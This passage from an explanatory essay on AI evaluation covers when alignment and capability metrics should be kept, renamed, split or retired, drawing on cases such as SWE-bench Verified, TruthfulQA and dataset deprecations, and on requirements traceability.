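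If the surviving claim still meets the original requirement, researchers can keep the metric. If the claim is useful but the metric's name is misleading, they should rename it. If no single claim is true of the total score but separate claims are true of its parts, they should split the metric. They should retire it only if no useful claim survives.

The decision applies to a particular use, so a score can be worth keeping for one purpose but not another. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for deprecating benchmarks, or formally telling people to stop using them. It likewise recommends separate lists of deprecated benchmarks for different contexts.

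### From finding to action

| Finding | Action | What speaks against it | Wording a paper may still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions changed, but scores behave as intended | Keep the metric and correct the descriptions | Newer users may need a measure of the broader idea | "The model repeated few common misconceptions in short written answers." |
| Scores track capability | Keep the metric, but stop citing gains as separate safety work | The property may really improve with capability | "The score rose about as much as capability would predict." |
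| One name covers several dimensions | Split it and report the parts | Each part has fewer items, so its score is noisier | "The model declined 95% of direct harmful requests and 60% of requests for copyrighted text." |
| Gains vanish on an unoptimized measure | Retire it as evidence about models trained toward it | The second measure may be too crude to detect a gain | "Training raised the score, but independent raters saw no improvement." |
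| Nearly all models score near the top | Stop ranking leading models by it, but keep it as a minimum standard | A harder replacement may measure something else | "The model passed 98% of items, as most current models do." |

A paper can use the wording suggested for scores that track capability without determining whether the metric is poor or the property really improves, because the wording is true in either case.

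Splitting a metric makes each score less precise because it rests on fewer items. At HarmBench's overall pass rate of 67%, a score from all 398 items has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, while a score from 100 items has a margin of about 9. It is also hard to know how many parts to use, since seven attributes fitted the HarmBench data about as well as three. It is sensible to stop when further splitting would not change anyone's decision.

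When a metric is split, each part needs a name. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) discuss how researchers use "alignment" to mean reliable task performance, good effects on society and avoiding an AI takeover. They recommend narrower terms for what an experiment studies, such as "preference alignment", so that critics can dispute the result separately from the ideal behind it. Similarly, "rate of abandoning correct answers" is clumsier than "sycophancy" but much harder to misread. A narrow name hides the original concern, so a paper that reports the metric should explain the connection in a sentence.

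Saturation is a weaker reason to retire a safety metric than a capability metric. Once every model can solve a set of arithmetic problems, there is little point in testing models on them again. But a safety metric near its ceiling can still reveal a later decline. For example, if models refuse nearly all requests to write threatening letters, tracking the refusal rate would show whether later models refuse less often.

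### An audit from findings to a rewritten claim

Suppose the company with the help assistant wants to publish this sentence: "Our assistant scores 99% for politeness and treats users with respect." The invented results from earlier examples provide three findings:

- The share of papers that name the metric's original aim fell from 75% to 40%, mainly because developers of customer-service software had begun using it.
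- Across five assistants, the politeness ranking correlated at 0.9 with capability and at 0.6 with a second politeness test.
- Politeness training raised the score from 86% to 99%, but readers judged 73% of the trained assistant's replies free of contempt, against 76% for the comparison copy.

The citation finding alone would justify only correcting the descriptions. Correlations from five assistants justify a larger study but not a decision. The training result matters most because it rules out the gain the company predicted. The score therefore can't support claims about how respectful an assistant is if that assistant was trained on it.

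The company should rename the score "courteous-phrase rate", which describes what the scoring rule counts, and use the readers' judgments as its main evidence about respect. The published claim would then read: "In 99% of 500 test replies, our assistant used a courteous phrase and no insult. Readers judged 73% of its replies free of contempt, and politeness training did not detectably improve that figure."

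More data could make the claim less favourable. If the company had 5,000 replies from each version instead of 500 and the gap were still 3 points, the interval would narrow to between about −5 and −1, and the company would have to report that the training made the assistant slightly more contemptuous.

### Whether drift is a fault

Correcting later descriptions to match the founders' assumes that the founders had the better idea, which may not be true.

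Letting a metric's meaning change causes practical problems. If "sycophancy rate" means echoed opinions in one year and abandoned answers in another, the two numbers aren't comparable, and a developer can report whichever is lower. San Joaquin and colleagues list semantic drift, a change in the meaning of a task or its labels, among their grounds for deprecation. Jha and colleagues note that loose terms also mislead regulators, who might commission an audit for demographic bias when their main worry is an AI takeover.

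The case for letting concepts change is that people rarely define one well before trying to measure it. The philosopher Hasok Chang shows this in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a history of the thermometer. Early investigators couldn't check an instrument against the true temperature because they had no independent way of knowing it. They started with what felt hot or cold and accepted instruments that broadly agreed with those sensations. Later, they trusted the instruments over their sense of touch, since the same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold.

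In the 1840s, the physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers with others of the same type. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which investigators use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. If they had defined temperature as whatever the hand feels, they would have kept the errors of judging temperature by touch.

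Alignment metrics have had similar corrections. Anthropic's harmlessness instructions of April 2022 led it to reward evasive replies until it revised them that December. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, recommend this approach for datasets in general. In their development cycle, a team writes requirements and evaluates the dataset against them, but can revise the requirements when later work exposes a flaw.

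Chang's history is a good argument for changing a measure deliberately, but not for letting it change unnoticed. To tell an improvement from a loss, an analyst can ask whether anyone announced the change, argued for it, and checked the new measure against the old one. The two-option version of TruthfulQA meets all three conditions. Anthropic's December 2022 change meets the first two, but the check was weak because the researchers had also switched to different workers. Papers that present TruthfulQA as a test of general factual accuracy usually meet none of the conditions.

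The new measure should disagree with the old one where the reason for the change implies the old one was wrong, and agree with it elsewhere. For example, a better politeness grader should fail replies that thank the customer and then sneer, and pass blunt replies that help. If it also changed the result for hundreds of ordinary replies, it would probably be measuring something else.

Passing this test doesn't guarantee that a change to a metric is an improvement, and a change nobody announced may still be one. But readers can't tell whether the metric improved unless the people who changed it announce the change, argue for it and check it.

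### What happened when people withdrew datasets

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) examines six well-known datasets that their creators withdrew or cut down after outside criticism. The table shows four of them. MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs of faces, and DukeMTMC contained video of people on a university campus.

| Dataset | Who acted | Reason given | What happened next |
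|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Its creators, 2019 | Offensive categories for people | They removed over 600,000 images and kept the rest available |
| Tiny Images | Its creators, 2020 | Offensive images, too small to find and remove | Others went on sharing and citing it |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Microsoft, 2019 | "The research challenge is over" | Hundreds of later papers used its data |
| DukeMTMC | Its creators, 2019 | None on the website; an apology in the student newspaper | At least 135 later papers used its data |

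Only the creators of Tiny Images publicly asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, but its use continued. Somebody uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it. The DukeMTMC count comes from *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan. The count includes every paper published after the takedown, so some of the researchers had probably finished their experiments before the dataset was taken down.

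Use of a retired dataset may eventually fall. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, while an earlier study had found 21. Some of the fall may come from how the later study searched, since it found its projects through Google after a search of GitHub itself found none.

People withdrew most of these datasets over privacy or offensive content, not because the scores had lost their meaning. The cases therefore show how poorly withdrawal notices work, but not how often researchers retire a metric for drift. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues against withdrawal itself, because closing a dataset after an audit does little about the underlying faults and makes the data harder to study. It recommends a more restrictive licence instead. The equivalent for a metric is to keep an archived copy so that others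 can check old results.

### Two coding benchmarks retired in 2026

The best-documented recent case of a metric retired over validity concerns is SWE-bench Verified, a capability test. A model writes fixes for 500 real software problems, and automated tests grade them. OpenAI created the benchmark from an older one in 2024 and gave it up in February 2026 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

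Engineers had audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Those make up 16% of the whole benchmark. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved, and many of those may have been faulty. The leading models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from training.

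OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, made by Scale AI. The announcement reported a check for leaked solutions in the new benchmark but no audit of its tests, although bad tests were one of its two objections to the old benchmark. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. Many of the tests barely checked the required behaviour, and one accepted only an incorrect answer.

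Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's problems were broken and retracted the company's recommendation of the benchmark. A replacement therefore needs to be checked for every fault that led to the original being dropped.

No single organization decided either case. OpenAI could stop reporting SWE-Bench Pro scores but couldn't withdraw the benchmark, which belonged to another company. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

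Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) describes developers who kept reporting these scores in model releases and acknowledged in footnotes that models may have memorized some of the problems. By November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compared eight models on five coding benchmarks, but not on either of these two. One company's table is weak evidence that the field has stopped using them. Still, there is reason to expect benchmarks to fall out of use faster than training data because, as San Joaquin and colleagues note, developers can run a new benchmark on existing models without retraining them.

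### The cost of replacement, and who pays it

Replacing a metric breaks the record of progress. If a new politeness test gives this year's assistant 72 and the old test gave last year's 91, nobody can tell which assistant is more polite. The usual repair is to run both tests on the same models for a while and convert between them:

$$y = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x - \mu_X),$$

where $x$ is a score on the old test, $y$ the equivalent on the new one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the average and standard deviation of each test's scores. Suppose ten assistants average 85 on the old test with a standard deviation of 6, and 60 on the new test with a standard deviation of 12. An old score of 91 then corresponds to 72, so the two assistants are about equal.

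Converting old scores to a new test's scale works only if both tests measure the same attribute. If researchers replaced the old test because it missed contempt, an assistant's old score can't show how contemptuous the assistant was, so the honest course is to mark a break in the chart. If researchers save models' full replies, they can regrade them with a new scoring rule even after a developer withdraws the model.

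Clear labels prevent some confusion. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still shows the benchmark's results but labels it "Flawed", and warns that Epoch AI substantially upgraded its testing software in February 2026. *10 Simple Rules for Improving Your Standardized Fields and Terms* (2025) describes a similar practice for data standards. Maintainers keep the old term at its permanent address, mark it obsolete and add a pointer to its replacement. Maintainers of a renamed metric could likewise keep its old page, so that readers of older papers can find out what happened to it.

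Few people have much reason to review existing metrics. San Joaquin and colleagues observe that developers gain little by retiring benchmarks on which their models look good, and that a benchmark's creators may defend it to protect their reputations. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) adds that maintaining datasets is hard to fund and earns little recognition in a field that rewards record scores. Companies that sell rankings have a stronger motive, because worthless tests would make their rankings worthless too.

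Rival developers also have a motive, but a company might condemn a test simply because its own models do badly on it. Publishing the evidence guards against this. Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for not releasing its verdicts on individual problems in either audit. With those verdicts, others could have recomputed scores using only the sound problems.

San Joaquin and colleagues want public bodies, such as the EU's AI Office, to publish lists of deprecated benchmarks and hear appeals from the benchmarks' creators. Conferences could help with little effort by asking authors to confirm, when they submit a paper, that they haven't used a deprecated dataset. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) attributes this proposal to Luccioni and colleagues.

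### When to reopen the audit

Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices use requirements traceability to notice when a test no longer matches its purpose. They give every requirement an identifier and link it to the tests that check it, so anyone can look up which tests cover a requirement or why a test exists. When somebody edits the requirement or the test, their software marks the link as suspect until a person has reviewed it.

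Suppose a lift's doors must reopen when they touch a passenger, and engineers test this with a block the width of an arm. If someone extends the requirement to cover a child's fingers, the doors still pass the test, but the link between the requirement and the test is marked suspect. The mark means only that nobody has yet confirmed that the test is still right.

For an alignment metric, the links run from the requirement statement to the prompts and scoring rule, and from there to the published claims. The difficulty is that most changes happen outside any shared software, in another laboratory's paper or training run. Researchers therefore need a list of events that make a link suspect:

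- Someone changes the scoring method, including the model that grades replies. The analyst should grade a stored set of replies by both methods and read those on which they differ.
- A leaderboard adopts the metric. Many new readers will see only its name and category, and developers gain a reason to raise the score. The analyst should check the leaderboard's description and record results on a second measure before the pressure takes effect.
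- A developer uses the metric in training, or to choose which version to release. This calls for the before-and-after comparison.
- A new kind of model appears, such as one that reasons at length before answering or acts through software tools. The analyst should read a sample of its replies to see whether the scoring rule still classifies them correctly, as phrase matching failed to do for GPT-5 mini.
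- Someone revises the requirement itself, as Anthropic did in December 2022.

Each event affects only some of the links, so the analyst can usually repeat only one part of the audit. For example, a new grading model does not require recoding a hundred citations.

Developers seldom announce which tests they train on, so reviewers may miss the most important event on the list, which is a developer training on the metric's test. A metric that supports a safety claim should therefore also have a fixed date for its next review, even if none of the listed events seems to have happened.
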